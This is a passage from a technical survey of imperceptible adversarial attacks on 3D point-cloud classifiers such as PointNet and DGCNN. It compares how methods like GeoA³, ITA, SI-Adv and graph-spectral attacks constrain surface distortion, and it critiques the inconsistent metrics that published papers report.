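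More recent work mostly refines or defends Chamfer distance. Feng and Woodruff generated random clouds, then applied general shifts, collapsed many points onto a few, or added sparse spikes. They ranked 450 pairs of clouds by distance, and the Chamfer and EMD rankings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90. A version of Chamfer that used a distance halfway between straight-line and city-block matched EMD best in all five runs, but by less than 0.005. These tests used 40 points in 64 dimensions, where nearest neighbours behave quite differently than on a surface in 3D, so they only weakly support using Chamfer in attacks. Wu and colleagues, however, found only a weak correlation between Chamfer and EMD on completed 3D shapes.

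Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, propose reporting the two directions of Chamfer distance separately. They study image generators, for which one direction measures whether the generated images are realistic and the other whether they cover the variety of real ones. In a check with real photographs in place of generated ones, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 50,000 improved the coverage distance from 10.57 to 9.56 and left the realism distance at about 10.6. Reporting the directions separately would also help with attacks and would require no extra computation. For the half-empty grid, it would show a distance of zero in one direction and 0.0008 in the other. *APML* (2025) instead proposes a new training loss, which uses soft matching in place of a single nearest neighbour. It still includes Chamfer distance in its evaluation, but warns that a higher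 value does not always mean a visually worse cloud.

### Would a tight enough bound settle the matter?

If no point may move more than a tiny distance, it shouldn't matter how the neighbours move relative to one another. This is a good reply, and for a limit on each separate point it is correct. Two neighbours a distance h apart, each allowed to move by ε, can at most move 2ε relative to each other. The egg-box pattern then tilts their link by

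$$\theta = \arctan\frac{2\varepsilon}{h}$$

The tilt angle depends only on the ratio of the bound ε to the spacing. When ε is a quarter of the spacing, as in the grid example, the tilt is 27 degrees. At a tenth it is 11 degrees, and at a twentieth just under 6. *EdgeFormer* (2026), a paper on finding sharp edges in point clouds, similarly scales its test noise to 1%, 3% and 5% of a mean distance that represents the sampling density. At some small enough ratio, the roughness must become indistinguishable from the irregularities of ordinary sampling.

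Whether a bound on point movement is tight depends on the spacing between points. With 1,024 points on a sphere of radius 1, the spacing is about 0.11, and a bound of 0.01 allows the local surface to tilt by about 10 degrees. With 10,000 points, the spacing is about 0.035, and the same bound allows 29 degrees. Random sampling also puts some neighbours much closer together than average, so a bound based on the average spacing is too loose there. Reporting that every point moved less than 0.01 is therefore not enough alone to show that the surface stayed smooth.

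Tightening the limit on Chamfer distance does not solve the problem. To stop a single point on the grid from moving more than 0.01, the limit would have to be about 0.0000002, a thousandth of the Chamfer distance produced by each of the four example changes. The whole patch could then rise by only 0.0003, although lifting it does no harm to the shape. A much looser limit, just under 0.0002, would exclude the spike, but two samplings of the same object differ by more than that. Achlioptas and colleagues measured a difference of 0.0003 with 2,048 points, and it should be about twice as large with 1,024. A Chamfer limit that allows a fresh scan of an unchanged table would therefore also allow a table with a point sticking out by almost half the radius of the ball.

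Whether attacks can work within a tight bound depends on the classifier. The L2-only attack in *Eidos* fooled PointNet with an average norm of 0.071. Spread evenly, that would move each point by 0.002, a twentieth of the grid spacing, and hardly anyone would see it. The reply therefore has some force against an undefended PointNet. DGCNN is harder to fool. When Zhang and colleagues combined all their penalties, the average norm was 0.34 on PointNet and 2.37 on DGCNN, or about 0.01 and 0.07 per point. The DGCNN shift is two thirds of the spacing on the sphere. In the same comparison, another attack, SI-Adv, used an L-infinity bound of 0.16, well over the distance between neighbouring points on the sphere, so the bound alone did almost nothing to keep the surface smooth.

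## Constraining curvature, normals and the direction of movement

GeoA³ (Geometry-Aware Adversarial Attack), by Wen and colleagues, uses a local curvature term to compare neighbouring points. Later papers routinely compare their own attacks with it. Several of these attacks drop the curvature term and instead restrict the direction in which each point can move.

### How GeoA³ works

Before the search starts, GeoA³ estimates a normal $n_p$ for every clean point p, the direction in which its 16 nearest neighbours spread out least. It gets this direction from the covariance matrix of the offsets to them:

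$$C = \sum_{q \in N(p)} (q-p)(q-p)^\top$$

On the right-angled edge of a box, the two smallest eigenvalues of C are equal, so the estimated normal can point in any direction perpendicular to the edge, depending on small variations in sampling. Any attack that relies on normals estimated this way has the same problem at edges.

The next step is a curvature estimate for each point:

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p \rVert},\, n_p \right\rangle\right|$$

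A neighbour in the tangent plane contributes 0, and a neighbour straight above or below p contributes 1. On a sphere of radius r, a neighbour at distance d contributes d/(2r), so the estimate rises with the true curvature but also with the spacing of the points. Because of the absolute value, a bump and a dent of the same size get the same score.

During the search, GeoA³ matches each altered point p' to the nearest clean point p. It computes κ' at p' from the neighbours of p' in the altered cloud, but with the normal of p. The penalty is the average squared mismatch:

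$$C_{\mathrm{curv}} = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{p'} \left(\kappa'(p') - \kappa(p)\right)^2$$

Wen and colleagues reuse the clean point cloud's normals because it saves time. It also keeps the curvature estimate from coming out too low at a tall spike, where all the neighbours lie far below the point and a recomputed normal would point sideways. The drawback is that a flat patch that tilts without bending counts as more curved.

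The full penalty is a weighted sum:

$$C_{\mathrm{geo}} = C_{\mathrm{Chamfer}} + 0.1\, C_{\mathrm{Hausdorff}} + 1.0\, C_{\mathrm{curv}}$$

GeoA³ adds this to the cross-entropy loss for the target class, with an overall weight that starts at 2,500 and changes over ten rounds of binary search, each with 500 steps.

On the flat grid, the clean curvature is zero everywhere. In the egg box, the links to a point's four nearest neighbours tilt by 27 degrees, so with k = 4 the estimate is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.2. With 16 neighbours, half of them are at the same height as the point itself, and the penalty drops to 0.028. The spike has an estimate close to 1 at the raised point and 0 at the other 1,023, so its penalty is only about 0.001 with either number of neighbours. The curvature term is an average, just like Chamfer distance, and a single bad point hardly affects it. With 16 neighbours and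 the standard weights, the whole penalty looks like this:

| Change | Chamfer | 0.1 × Hausdorff | Curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spike | 0.0002 | 0.0203 | 0.0010 | 0.0214 |
| B, egg box | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0277 | 0.0279 |
| C, lift | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| D, slide | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The summed loss penalizes both the spike and the egg box more than 100 times as much as the lift or the slide, which no single term does. The Hausdorff term raises the loss for the spike, and the curvature term raises it for the egg box.

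### What each term contributes

In the PointNet experiment that tested the Chamfer and Hausdorff terms, Wen and colleagues also removed the curvature term, exchanged the losses and ran three older attacks. They used 25 clouds from each of ten ModelNet40 classes, and every attack succeeded on all of them before statistical outlier removal (SOR). The table shows the percentage of attacks that still worked after SOR deleted a given share of the points.

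| Attack | 1% deleted | 5% | 10% | 20% | Regularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³, full penalty | 83.47 | 52.61 | 31.58 | 11.71 | 0.0968 |
| without Chamfer | 82.17 | 50.08 | 30.24 | 10.01 | 0.1020 |
| without curvature | 53.85 | 14.88 | 5.57 | 2.00 | 0.1055 |
| without Hausdorff | 24.51 | 11.68 | 6.60 | 3.12 | 0.1588 |
| with the margin loss | 78.62 | 44.98 | 21.16 | 4.44 | 0.0819 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.1772 |
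| the same with cross-entropy | 3.21 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.1956 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.1658 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.84 | 14.50 | 11.12 | 8.12 | 0.1602 |

Removing the Chamfer term makes little difference at any level of SOR deletion. The Hausdorff term matters most when SOR deletes only 1% of the points, because those ten or so points are the worst outliers. When SOR deletes 10%, the attack does slightly worse without the curvature term than without the Hausdorff term. Wen and colleagues explain that the curvature term spreads the change more evenly over the cloud, so the attack no longer depends on a few points that SOR can remove. The results in the grid are consistent with this explanation.

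The choice of loss accounts for little of the gap between GeoA³ and Xiang and colleagues' attack, as the two rows with exchanged losses show. GeoA³ still survives 78.62% of the time with the margin loss, while the older attack's survival rises only to 3.21% with cross-entropy. The result also held for denser clouds, with 80.80% survival at 4,096 points. Viewers mostly judged GeoA³'s clouds closer to the originals than those of Xiang and colleagues.

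The last column gives a separate regularity score, where lower is better. It averages the distances from each point's neighbours to the local tangent plane and takes the largest average in the cloud. Removing the curvature term raises the score only slightly, from 0.0968 to 0.1055, as one would expect of a maximum. The printed formula uses freshly computed normals, which also makes the score a poor gauge of tall spikes. On the grid, the score rises with the height of the spike up to about 0.05. Above that, the normal turns sideways, and a spike of 0.45 scores about 0.04.

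### Keeping points close to their neighbours

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, had already tried a simpler local term. For each altered point they take the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours, $d_p$, and penalise it only where it is unusually large:

$$D_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p w_p\, d_p$$

The weight $w_p$ is 1 if $d_p$ exceeds a threshold, set at 1.1 standard deviations of the $d_p$ values, and 0 otherwise. Their objective gives this term a weight of 3 and a one-sided Chamfer distance a weight of 5. They limit each point's movement to 0.1 and forbid inward movement, since a scanner cannot record points inside an object. If a displacement has a negative inner product with the normal, they either cancel it or keep only the part along the surface.

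Apart from the squaring, $d_p$ is the quantity that SOR uses to decide which points to delete, so keeping it low should help an attack survive that defence. In Wen and colleagues' test, 23.84% of these attacks survived the mildest SOR, compared with 1.42% of Xiang and colleagues' attacks. But points can be close to their neighbours without lying on a smooth surface. The egg box raises the squared distance to the four nearest neighbours only from 0.0016 to 0.0020, and crowding the points together lowers it. Wen and colleagues report that Tsai and colleagues' clouds have visibly rugged surfaces.

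The order of the two attacks under SOR is less certain than the table makes it look. In *3D-ANC* (2025), a paper on defences, SOR weakened GeoA³ more than it weakened an attack based on neighbour distances. It raised DGCNN's accuracy from 4.8% to 24.3% under GeoA³, and from 12.5% to 17.5% under the neighbour-distance attack.

### Moving only along the normal

A penalty discourages bad movements, and the search can still make them if the gain is large enough. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, rule most of them out from the start. Their attack, ITA, moves each point only along its normal $u_i$:

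$$p'_i = p_i + \Delta_i u_i, \qquad |\Delta_i| < B$$

Restricting each point to movement along its normal leaves one number per point to optimize instead of three. B is usually 0.02, and the objective also contains one-sided Chamfer and Hausdorff terms. Liu and Hu argue that GeoA³ leaves uneven patches because it lets points move in all three dimensions and relies on the curvature loss to correct the distortion. They argue that moving points along their normals amounts to slightly enlarging or shrinking the object, so the points stay evenly spread and the curvature is preserved without a separate loss.

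The zooming comparison holds only if neighbours move the same way by similar amounts, which the formula does not require. The egg box moves points only along their normals. With B at 0.02, it could tilt the links on the grid by 45 degrees, or by 20 degrees at the 0.11 spacing of 1,024 points on a sphere. The main protection for the surface is that the movements are small. The average L2 norm against PointNet was 0.14, or about 0.0045 per point if spread evenly, which would tilt links at the sphere's spacing by at most 5 degrees.

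Liu and Hu also compared several attacks under the same limit on how far each point could move. At a limit of 0.01, ITA reached its targets 93% of the time, GeoA³ 79% and Xiang and colleagues' attack 13%. At 0.02, the rates were 100%, 88% and 24%. These results don't show that the normal is the best direction. An attack that can move points freely within the same radius can produce every cloud that ITA can, so a perfect search over free movements would do at least as well. ITA probably did better because it is easier to search over one number per point, and because GeoA³ has extra penalties.

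Some of the published distances should be compared with care. ITA's regularity score on PointNet was 0.0671, against 0.0968 for GeoA³ and 0.1772 for Xiang and colleagues' attack. The last two numbers match those reported by Wen and colleagues to four decimals, so Liu and Hu probably copied them, and ITA may have been tested on different randomly chosen clouds. Liu and Hu also report a point-to-plane distance, which counts only the part of each displacement along the normal. This is a sensible measure for surfaces, but the value for ITA on PointNet is 0.0927, more than four times the furthest that any point was allowed to move, so it must be on a different scale.

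Wen and colleagues give a better argument for normal movement. If an altered cloud is only a different sampling of the original surface, anyone who rebuilds the surface and samples it again gets a harmless cloud. They therefore made a second version of GeoA³ for their reconstruction and printing tests. After each step, it finds the nearest clean point for each point and keeps only the part of the displacement along that clean point's normal. An additional penalty keeps the spacing between points even. The aim is to change the shape itself, because that change may survive resampling.

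### Moving only along the surface

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, chose the opposite direction. Their attack, SI-Adv, keeps each point in its tangent plane, on the reasoning that a point which slides along a surface leaves the shape alone. It gives every point its own coordinate system with the third axis along the normal, sets the third component of the gradient to zero, takes a step, and converts back. This has the same effect as subtracting the normal part of the gradient g:

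$$g_{\mathrm{tan}} = g - (g \cdot n)\, n$$

SI-Adv takes 50 steps of size 0.007 and recomputes the coordinate systems after each one. The only limit is the loose L-infinity bound of 0.16. With no distance penalty, the attack needs no binary search, and it took 1.3 seconds per cloud on PointNet, compared with 4.9 for Xiang and colleagues' attack. It fooled PointNet on 99.8% of clouds. After SOR it still worked on 97.4%, compared with 69.6% for GeoA³ and 12.0% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. These attacks were untargeted, which partly explains why the older two did better here than in Wen and colleagues' table.

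On a flat patch SI-Adv can produce neither the spike nor the egg box. It can produce the slide, and it can also push every second column of points onto the next one and leave gaps. On a curved surface, the tangent plane and the surface separate. A point that moves a distance t along the tangent plane of a sphere of radius r ends up above the surface by

$$\sqrt{r^2 + t^2} - r \approx \frac{t^2}{2r}$$

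Moving a point 0.05 along a tangent to a sphere of radius 1 leaves it about 0.001 off the surface, which is too little to see. The same movement across a chair leg of radius 0.05 leaves the point 0.02 off the surface, and a movement of 0.16 leaves it 0.12 off, more than twice the radius of the leg.

Small steps keep the point much closer to the surface. If the attack finds a new tangent plane after each step of length s, the squared distance from the axis of the leg grows by only s² per step. Covering 0.16 in steps of 0.007 would then leave the point 0.01 off the surface. Huang and colleagues propose this remedy, acknowledging that points can escape from strongly curved surfaces. But it depends on good normals, which they concede are least reliable at edges and corners. Normals are just as unreliable on a thin chair leg. With 1,024 points, the typical spacing is larger than the radius of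 the leg, so a point's 16 nearest neighbours lie all around the leg and the "tangent plane" may cut through the middle.

### The two directions compared

Liu and Hu move points along the normal to preserve the geometry, while Huang and colleagues avoid moving them in that direction for the same reason. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2024) ran both attacks and GeoA³ under one set-up. The attacks were untargeted, and all of them succeeded on every cloud. The table shows the ModelNet40 results, including those for Tang, Du and colleagues' own attack, which uses a learned field to pull points back towards the surface.

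| Victim | Attack | L2 norm | Hausdorff (× 100) | Curvature mismatch (× 100) | Regularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | GeoA³ | 1.307 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.121 |
| PointNet | ITA (normal) | 0.534 | 0.414 | 0.555 | 0.122 |
| PointNet | SI-Adv (tangent) | 0.731 | 2.595 | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| PointNet | Point-to-surface field | 0.366 | 0.358 | 0.260 | 0.115 |
| DGCNN | GeoA³ | 1.585 | 0.546 | 0.741 | 0.119 |
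| DGCNN | ITA (normal) | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.971 | 0.114 |
| DGCNN | SI-Adv (tangent) | 1.087 | 1.691 | 0.666 | 0.143 |
| DGCNN | Point-to-surface field | 0.619 | 0.316 | 0.516 | 0.110 |

Each of the three older attacks has the weakness its design suggests. ITA moves points the least but roughens the surface the most. Its curvature mismatch was the highest of the three on both of these classifiers and on a third, PointConv, and again on all three with ShapeNetPart. That contradicts Liu and Hu, who expected movement along the normals to give a smaller curvature loss than GeoA³. SI-Adv keeps most of the surface smooth but lets a few points stray far from it. Its Hausdorff distance on ModelNet40 was three to six times that of ITA. These values are probably squared distances, in which case 0.026 means a worst gap of 0.16, the most the bound allows. GeoA³ has no such stray points and a moderate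 curvature mismatch, but its L2 norm is by far the largest because its penalty lets points slide into one another's positions.

Direction may not fully explain why SI-Adv moves points farther than ITA. ITA has distance penalties and a tight bound, while SI-Adv has neither, so some of the difference comes from the search. Nobody seems to have run the same search with only the direction changed. Until someone does, the best guide is probably how far points must move relative to their spacing. Movement along the normal is safe when the classifier can be fooled by movements far smaller than the spacing, as PointNet can. When the classifier is harder to fool and the object has broad smooth surfaces, tangent movement does less harm to the shape. Neither is reliable on thin or sharp-edged objects, because both need normals that are not in the data.

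### Pulling points back to the surface

Tang, Du and colleagues argue that a fairly large movement can go unnoticed if the point ends up on the original surface. Instead of fixing the direction in advance, they correct it as the search goes on. They train a denoising network on noisy point clouds, and from any position in space it gives the direction in which the density of surface points rises fastest, which near an object is the way back to the surface. At each step the attack takes an ordinary gradient direction $d_i$ and adds a pull:

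$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \theta\, \lVert p'_i - p_i \rVert\, \frac{F(p'_i)}{\lVert F(p'_i) \rVert}$$

F is the learned field and θ is 0.5. This method needs no tangent plane, so the error that grows with t² does not arise in the same way. The field can also correct a point that has already drifted off the surface.

Adding the field to the same attack roughly halved both the Chamfer distance, from 0.00023 to 0.00011, and the curvature mismatch, from 0.0050 to 0.0026. Reversing the field made every measure worse. The gain is surprisingly large given the formula. A point 0.1 from its starting position gets a pull of length 0.05, which turns a direction of length 1 by at most 3 degrees. Perhaps these small corrections add up over many steps.

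A second test fits the account of tangent movement well. When Tang, Du and colleagues added the field to SI-Adv, its Hausdorff distance fell from 0.026 to 0.018 and its regularity score from 0.220 to 0.160, so the field reduced the fault that the tangent plane causes. It helped two plain gradient attacks less in this respect, and their Hausdorff distances both stayed at 0.044.

The strength of the method's pull depends on how far a point is from where it started rather than from the surface, so a point that has slid harmlessly along a table top gets the same pull as one that has risen the same distance above it. The field also doesn't keep the points evenly spaced, and near a narrow gap it could draw a point towards the wrong part of the object. On ShapeNetPart, the method's curvature mismatch was higher than GeoA³'s for all three classifiers (0.025 against 0.017 on DGCNN).

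### Work since 2025

Recent papers still use these attacks as standard benchmarks. *PWAVEP* (2026), on defences, describes a normal-direction attack and SI-Adv as leading examples of the geometric approach. Some new attacks, however, have gone back to global distances. In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) adjust the step size for each cloud and each point, and score the results only by Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and the L2 norm. Their better version fooled DGCNN on every ModelNet40 cloud with an average norm of 0.30, compared with 1.10 for SI-Adv and 2.20 for GeoA³. Spread evenly, a norm of 0.30 moves each point by 0.009. They did not measure curvature, so the roughness of the surfaces is unknown, but movements this small can't add much. These results, and those of the L2-only attack in *Eidos*, suggest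 that a better search for small movements may achieve more than another surface term.

*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) moves only a few points, and its results confirm on real objects that the curvature term misses isolated spikes. When the attack moved about 30 points on PointNet, the curvature mismatch was 0.0015 and the Hausdorff distance 0.003. When it moved only two, the curvature mismatch fell to 0.0004, even though the two points formed conspicuous spikes and the Hausdorff distance rose to 0.061. The other distances in the paper's table imply that these Hausdorff values are squared, so the farthest point in the two-point attack was about 0.25 from the original cloud.

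Baseline figures also vary a lot between papers. The published Chamfer distances for SI-Adv against DGCNN on ModelNet40, multiplied by 10,000, are 6.3 from Huang and colleagues, 7.1 from Tang, Du and colleagues, 8.9 from Tang, Hao and colleagues and 14.9 from Chen and colleagues. GeoA³'s curvature mismatch on the same classifier is 0.0074 in one of these papers and 0.0170 in another, although the two share several authors. A new attack that halves a published figure may therefore be no better than the older attack, so a tester should rerun the older attacks on the same clouds.

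*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) raises a different complaint, that perturbations with geometric constraints remain too closely tied to the gradients of the network they were made for. The constraints themselves keep accumulating. Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, add up four of them with equal weights: Chamfer distance, the mismatch in normals, the mismatch in curvature, and a smoothness term that compares the displacement of each point with the average displacement of its neighbours:

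$$L_{\mathrm{lap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\lVert \delta_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \delta_j \right\rVert^2$$

The smoothness term most directly addresses the problem in the grid example. With 16 neighbours, it is zero for the lift and the slide, 0.0001 for the egg box and 0.0002 for the spike, and it needs no normals. The normal mismatch adds nothing for the egg box, because on a regular grid the bumps around each point cancel out and the estimated normal stays vertical. But weighting the terms equally removes much of the smoothness term's benefit. The Chamfer distance in this sum is unsquared, so it is 0.02 for both the egg box and the lift, 200 times the difference between their smoothness terms.

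## Constraining the frequencies of the whole shape

The smoothness term in *Topo-ADV* compares neighbouring points directly. Several other attacks use the graph Fourier transform, which rewrites a shape as a sum of patterns, some of which vary slowly over the whole object while others change sharply between neighbouring points. An attacker can then limit the change to each pattern separately, for instance by altering the fine detail but not the overall shape.

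### From a neighbour graph to frequencies

The transform starts from the neighbour graph. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of linked points and a 0 everywhere else. The degree matrix D has each point's number of links on its diagonal, and the graph Laplacian is L = D − A. If h is a list with one number per point, such as its height, then

$$h^\top L h = \sum_{(i,j)} (h_i - h_j)^2$$

where the sum counts each link once. This quantity, the Laplacian energy, is small when linked points have similar numbers.

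Because L is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The Laplacian energy of each eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. This is why, as *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) explains, the eigenvectors with low eigenvalues are smoother, and why the eigenvalues can serve as frequencies. The first eigenvector has eigenvalue 0 and the same value at every point, while the last ones keep switching sign between neighbours. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U, the transform and its inverse are

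$$\hat h = U^\top h, \qquad h = U \hat h$$

The x, y and z coordinates are three such lists, so a cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024 frequencies with three coefficients each. In these terms the Laplacian energy is $\sum_k \lambda_k \hat h_k^2$, which weights high frequencies most heavily.

The same calculation works for displacements. On the flat grid, with links only between adjacent points, the spike changes the height difference across four links by 0.45, so its Laplacian energy is 4 × 0.45² = 0.81. The egg box has a difference of 0.02 across all 1,984 links, which gives 0.79. The lift and the slide have zero energy because adjacent points move by the same amount.

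Laplacian energy therefore separates the egg box from the lift, which none of the five global distances could do. The spike and the egg box have nearly the same Laplacian energy, but dividing by the squared L2 norm gives an average frequency of 4.0 for the spike and 7.75 for the egg box. *Learning Time-Varying Graph Signals via Koopman* (2025) sets out the bound that Laplacian energy cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue times the squared L2 norm. The largest eigenvalue on this grid is 7.98, so the egg box is almost as rough as a change of its size can be.

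### An attack on the coefficients

Hu, Liu and Hu (2022), in *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks*, introduced the Graph Spectral Domain Attack (GSDA). They began with one airplane from ModelNet40, linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours. Here they measured energy as the sum of squared coefficients, unweighted by the eigenvalues. The lowest 32 of the 1,024 frequencies held almost 90% of the energy, and the lowest 256 held almost 97%. A cloud rebuilt from the lowest 32 was still roughly an airplane, and one rebuilt from the lowest 256 recovered more of the shape but not the engines.

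These percentages make the fine detail seem smaller than it is. The squared coefficients add up to the sum of the points' squared distances from the origin, so they mostly measure the size of the object. If the points lie about 0.5 from the centre, the remaining 3% corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 per point, close to the usual spacing between points. The airplane also seems to be an unusually simple case. A longer follow-up, *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (Liu, Hu and Li, 2022), examined all 12,311 ModelNet40 objects and found that reaching 90% took about 400 frequencies.

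Hu and colleagues then added noise of 0.2 to each of 32 consecutive frequencies in each part of the airplane's spectrum. At low frequencies, the noise bent the overall shape but left the surface smooth. At middle frequencies, it made the shape much rougher. At high frequencies, it destroyed local detail and produced stray points, although the silhouette partly survived.

GSDA transforms the clean cloud, adds an adjustable change to every coefficient, transforms the result back and gives it to the classifier. It adjusts the changes over 500 steps to minimize a cross-entropy loss for the target class. The objective also includes Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, with weights of 5.0 and 0.5, so the attack still depends on global distance losses.

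In tests on 250 clouds, GSDA always made PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN predict the target class. The next table gives perturbation sizes from the follow-up paper for GSDA, its improved version GSDA++, and AOF, an attack on low frequencies. The regularity score is the one Wen and colleagues used for GeoA³.

| Victim | Attack | L2 norm | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Regularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
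| PointNet | GeoA³ | 0.439 | 0.0064 | 0.0175 | 0.097 |
| PointNet | SI-Adv | 0.300 | 0.0002 | 0.0228 | 0.099 |
| PointNet | AOF | 0.414 | 0.0179 | 0.0336 | 0.126 |
| PointNet | GSDA | 0.174 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 0.082 |
| PointNet | GSDA++ | 0.152 | 0.0006 | 0.0028 | 0.063 |
| DGCNN | GeoA³ | 0.493 | 0.0176 | 0.0402 | 0.117 |
| DGCNN | SI-Adv | 0.288 | 0.0006 | 0.0219 | 0.112 |
| DGCNN | AOF | 0.458 | 0.0265 | 0.0370 | 0.162 |
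| DGCNN | GSDA | 0.216 | 0.0104 | 0.1401 | 0.113 |
| DGCNN | GSDA++ | 0.173 | 0.0072 | 0.0135 | 0.096 |

GSDA does well on PointNet, but its Hausdorff distance on DGCNN, 0.1401, is the worst in the table. That value is squared, so the farthest point was typically about 0.37 from the original cloud. Working with frequencies evidently doesn't prevent outliers. On PointNet, GSDA did survive statistical outlier removal better than GeoA³. After 10% of the points were removed, 72.5% of GSDA's attacks still worked, compared with 31.6% of GeoA³'s.

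### Why an equal bound on the coefficients changes nothing

Hu and colleagues first state GSDA as a search under an L2 bound on the change in the coefficients. Let δ be the displacements and $\hat\delta = U^\top \delta$ their coefficients. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles, so $UU^\top$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\lVert \hat\delta \rVert_2^2 = \delta^\top U U^\top \delta = \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$$

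The transform only rotates the space of possible displacements. An L2 bound of 0.32 on the coefficients therefore allows the same clouds as an L2 bound of 0.32 on the coordinates, including the egg box and the lift. The airplane test illustrates this, because its three disturbances were also equally large in coordinates but still looked quite different.

Plain gradient descent on the coefficients doesn't add a preference for any frequencies either. If g is the gradient for the coordinates, the gradient for the coefficients is $U^\top g$. A step of $-\eta U^\top g$ in the coefficients becomes $-\eta U U^\top g = -\eta g$ in the coordinates, which is the step an ordinary attack would take.

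GSDA, however, uses the Adam optimizer, which scales the step for each variable separately, so the choice of variables matters. Adam's first step changes every variable with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. In an ordinary attack on PointNet, this moves only the critical points. In GSDA, each coefficient depends on all the points, so updating the coefficients moves nearly the whole cloud. This may explain part of GSDA's resistance to outlier removal, since the attack relies less on a few points. Optimizing coefficients does not guarantee a smooth perturbation, because a first step of equal size at every frequency puts three quarters of its squared length into the 768 highest frequencies.

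The published sizes contradict the identity. For GSDA on PointNet, Hu and colleagues report an L2 norm of 0.174 for the coordinates and 3.451 for the coefficients, although by their definitions the two should be equal. For GSDA++ the figures are 0.152 and 0.758. The ratio differs between the two attacks, so a constant scale factor can't explain the mismatch. The larger figures fit the Chamfer distances better. An L2 norm of 0.174 allows a Chamfer distance of at most 0.00006, even with both directions added, but the reported value is 0.0007. A few clouds with very large changes could also raise the average Chamfer distance, but they couldn't make the two norms differ. If 3.451 is correct, GSDA moved each point by about 0.11, the typical spacing between points on a sphere, and the table's L2 column is of little use.

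### Choosing which frequencies to protect

To favour some shapes of change over others, a spectral bound has to weight the frequencies unequally:

$$\sum_k w_k \lVert \hat\delta_k \rVert^2$$

Setting $w_k = \lambda_k$ gives the Laplacian energy, which penalises roughness. Computing it takes no transform, only a sum of the squared differences over the links. The smoothness term in *Topo-ADV* is almost the same, but uses $w_k = \lambda_k^2$.

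GSDA's actual algorithm also treats frequencies unequally. It replaces the overall bound with a separate cap on each coefficient, which may change by up to three times its clean size. The cap is meant to preserve the usual pattern of large low-frequency and small high-frequency coefficients, but it is very loose. By the estimate for the airplane, the top 768 frequencies alone could move each point by about 0.26. The cap also depends on the object's orientation. If a table top lies exactly at height zero, all its height coefficients are zero, and the attack cannot raise or roughen it unless the table is tilted. In practice, most of the constraint probably comes from the Chamfer and Hausdorff terms. The paper's experiments vary the transform, the number of neighbours, the cap and the frequency band, but none of them runs the same search and penalties on ordinary coordinates.

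Some attacks allow only low frequencies, which rules out most roughness. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier attack by Mariani and colleagues that required the deformation to be smooth as well as small in norm. *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (2021) builds each displacement from the first b eigenfunctions of the surface, so the attack has to find 3b numbers instead of 3n. On the grid, keeping only the lowest 100 frequencies would leave the lift and the slide intact, remove nearly all of the egg box, and flatten the 0.45 spike into a bump about 0.04 high.

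AOF (Attack on Frequency) also favours low frequencies, but because changes there should fool networks other than the one under attack as well. In *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that classifiers rely mainly on low frequencies, after testing them on clouds rebuilt from only the lowest 100 frequencies. PointNet still recognised 96.5% of its training objects, compared with 99.8% for the complete clouds, and DGCNN recognised 88.5%, compared with 100%.

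AOF therefore adjusts only the lowest 100 frequencies. Its objective gives a weight of 0.75 to fooling the classifier with the complete altered cloud and 0.25 to fooling it with the low-frequency version. The attack fooled PointNet on 99.9% of clouds and DGCNN on 96.7%. Clouds made to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 29.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. Liu and colleagues describe the result as slight deformation rather than outliers. AOF's poor regularity scores in the table are surprising for a smooth deformation. One likely reason is that AOF cuts off each point's movement separately at 0.18, which puts some high-frequency change back. Another is that the lowest 100 frequencies include fairly fine patterns, the finest of which goes from crest to trough in about three steps on the grid.

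GSDA++ instead protects the low frequencies. It multiplies each frequency by a learned factor and penalises the L2 difference between the two clouds when only their lowest 400 frequencies are kept. With this penalty, the Chamfer distance on DGCNN fell from 0.0164 to 0.0072 and the regularity score from 0.108 to 0.096. These are real improvements, but the penalty also discourages movement in general, and Liu and colleagues don't compare it with an equally strong penalty on all frequencies.

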